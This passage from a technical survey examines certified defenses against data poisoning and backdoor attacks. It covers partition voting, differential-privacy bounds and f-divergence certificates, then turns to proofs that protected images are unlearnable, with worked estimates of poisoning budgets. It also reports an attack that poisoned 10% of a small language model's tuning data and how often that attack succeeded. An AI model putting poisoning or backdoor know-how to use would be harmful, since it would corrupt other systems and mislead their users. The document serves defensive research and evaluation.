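Most of the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 altered 500 images, or 1% of the training set, which is 125 times the best certified budget for that dataset. The certified defense's accuracy of 70.16% is far below the roughly 92% reached by the networks in those attack experiments, although the different network design may explain part of the gap. The certified budgets apply to the median test image, so a poisoner who can choose the target may find one with no guarantee.

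More groups would not solve the problem. Even a unanimous vote can withstand no more than $k/2$ changes, and each altered image counts as two, so certifying 500 altered images takes at least 2,000 groups. On CIFAR-10, each group would then have only about 25 images to cover ten classes. With 1,000 groups, accuracy without poison was already down to 44.52%.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that this is largely a limit of learning. If its conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, as long as the networks learn from as little data as possible. Better certificates would then depend mainly on learning from fewer examples.

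Levine and Feizi got a stronger guarantee by assuming that poisoners could change only labels, which let every network learn image features from the whole dataset. With the CIFAR-10 training data split into 1,000 groups, accuracy was 89.02%, and the predictions for half of the test images were certified against 392 changed labels. This guarantee doesn't cover clean-label poisons.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) supplements image features with information from text when adapting a pretrained model to a few examples. It certifies 96% accuracy with three poisoned examples on CIFAR-FS, a benchmark for learning from small samples.

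### Newer certificates

Several newer methods also limit the size of each change, which suits clean-label poisons better. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train each network on a small random sample of the data with added noise. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a sample of 50 images contains no poison about 60% of the time, and the noise weakens any poison that gets in. The method takes 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

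In classifying handwritten digits as ones or sevens, Rose and Oprea certify more than 45% accuracy against a backdoor attack that poisons 2% of the training images. That is twice the share poisoned in the CIFAR-10 attacks, but the task is much easier. A program that always answered "one" would also be immune to poisoning and would be right about half the time.

The allowed changes are also small. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor experiments, each altered image may move a Euclidean distance of 0.5, but a perturbation of 16/255 can move all 3,072 values a distance of

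$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{16}{255} \approx 3.5.$$

On MNIST, by a distance of 2 the certificate was hardly better than one that allowed changes of any size.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) improves the guarantee for DP-SGD, which adds noise to training gradients. According to the paper, earlier work certified less than it could have because it summarized privacy too coarsely. The new analysis tracks the full trade-off between the two usual privacy parameters through every training step.

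The paper's settings and its Gaussian approximation allow a rough estimate of the budget. In eight epochs on CIFAR-10, the network takes about 3,125 steps, each including an image with probability 128/50,000, and the noise multiplier is 3. A prediction on which 99% of the trained networks agree would survive $R$ additions or removals as long as

$$R \times \frac{128}{50{,}000} \times \frac{\sqrt{3125}}{3} < 2.33,$$

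which gives $R = 48$, or 24 altered images. That is about 0.05% of the training set, several times the median budget for partition voting but still a twentieth of the attack budget. The networks also start from ImageNet weights, which the guarantee treats as clean. The trainer averages over 50 augmented copies of each image to recover some accuracy, while the guarantee comes from the noise and from limiting the size of the gradients.

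A certificate can cover a larger share of the data if the changes are faint and the task is simple. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates the range of weights that training could reach under any allowed poisoning. It tests this on a classifier fine-tuned to detect one condition in medical eye scans, using batches of 6,000 images. With about 500 poisoned images per batch (about 8%) and pixel changes above 0.02 (about 5/255), the certified accuracy fell below that of the model before fine-tuning. This result is for fine-tuning an already trained model on a two-class task.

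Certified defenses may stop far more poison than they guarantee. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that poisoned 10% of the data used to tune a small language model. For one topic, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.49% of the time against a vote among 20 models. That vote can certify protection against at most ten changes to the training data, so the evidence of protection beyond that comes from testing this particular attack, as it does in a test of augmentation.

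### When every image is altered

Certificates for a small number of poisoned images do not apply to an unlearnable dataset, so they do not guarantee that the trainer's model will work. If the owner adds noise to every image, every group in a partition vote contains altered images, and every vote can change. Random sampling no longer helps because no sample is clean. In the privacy bound, $l$ becomes 50,000, so the exponent $l\varepsilon$ is enormous for any practical $\varepsilon$.

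A certificate could instead limit the total size of the changes across the dataset. But noise of 8/255 on all of CIFAR-10 can amount to a Euclidean distance of

$$\sqrt{50{,}000 \times 3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 389.$$

Levine and Feizi report that the largest guarantee of this kind in earlier work was 2, for 13,007 images of ones and sevens.

### Proofs of unlearnability

Image owners need the opposite kind of proof, one that puts an upper limit on the trainer's accuracy. This is harder to provide because an owner can't control how someone else trains, while a trainer who wants a certified defense can choose a training method that suits the proof. A trainer might even start with a model that already recognizes the objects, so any such limit depends on an assumption about the trainer.

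Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, presented at a security conference in 2025, make an assumption about the finished network's weights. The owner trains a surrogate with weights $\hat\theta$ on the protected images, adds Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ to the weights 1,000 times, and measures each resulting network's accuracy on clean test images. The theorem concerns networks whose weights come from

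$$\mathcal{N}(\hat\theta + v,\, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|v\| \le \eta.$$

For every shift $v$ of length up to $\eta$, a network drawn at random from this distribution stays below the certified accuracy with probability at least $q$. The certified accuracy is roughly the value at quantile

$$\bar q = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \eta/\sigma\big)$$

of the measured accuracies, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $q = 0.9$, $\sigma = 0.8$ and $\eta = 1$, this is about the 99.4th percentile.

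At these settings on CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy was 13.43% for the paper's own noise and 14.33% for error-minimizing noise with one pattern per class. The theorem covers weights drawn at random around a surrogate's, not whatever weights a training method finds, so a trainer may still get a good model without contradicting it. For example, Liu, Zhao and Larson showed that converting images to grayscale defeats error-minimizing noise.

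Even networks close to the surrogate can be accurate. Wang, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a network that had learned from error-minimizing noise, using 5% to 10% of the clean training images. Small changes to its weights raised accuracy from about 10% to nearly 80%. The theorem allows this because adding random noise of scale 0.8 to an accurate network's weights can still produce mostly inaccurate networks.

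The paper's own noise resisted this kind of recovery much better. Fine-tuning its specially trained surrogate on clean images raised accuracy only from 10.68% to 12.98%. Wang, Xue and colleagues argue that the theorem applies to ordinary training because ten networks they trained on the protected images had similar weight distributions. But similar weights don't make a trained network a random draw. The team separates "certifiable" trainers from "general" ones, and the paper offers only test results against the general group, which it says includes almost all real attackers.

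*UTOPIA* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for tabular data. Its proof uses a simplified model of how the features vary and also covers random changes to a classifier's weights.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to avoid assumptions about the trainer. Their method increases the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier:

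$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[1 - \max_{c}\, p(c \mid x)\big].$$

The Bayes error is high when images with different labels are practically indistinguishable. Because the true label probabilities are unknown, the program estimates them from the labels of similar training images, using a ResNet-18's features to measure similarity. It then alters each image within a bound of 8/255 to raise the estimated error. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 5.65% to 24.53%.

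The theorem states that the estimate will not fall if the program takes small enough steps, but it doesn't guarantee any particular increase. The proof also has a gap, because it requires the gradient to change smoothly but shows only that the gradient is bounded, and the maximum in the formula can make the gradient jump. A separate result says that the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the dataset grows, but part of its error bound can grow exponentially with the number of features.

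More fundamentally, the Bayes error of the altered images doesn't limit accuracy on clean ones. Suppose all images in class A are at −1 on a line and all images in class B are at +1. An owner moves a quarter of each class to the other position, which raises the Bayes error from 0 to 25%. The best rule for the altered data still assigns −1 to A and +1 to B, so it classifies every clean image correctly.

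In the experiments, Zhang, Sun and colleagues did reduce accuracy on clean images. Ordinary training on fully protected CIFAR-10 produced a model with 28.12% accuracy, compared with 95.12% for training on the original images. When they protected half of the images, training on the whole collection gave 69.68% and training on the clean half alone gave 91.16%, so a trainer who could identify the protected images would do better to discard them. Adversarial training on the fully protected images gave a much more accurate model than ordinary training, so 28.12% is not the most a trainer can achieve with them.
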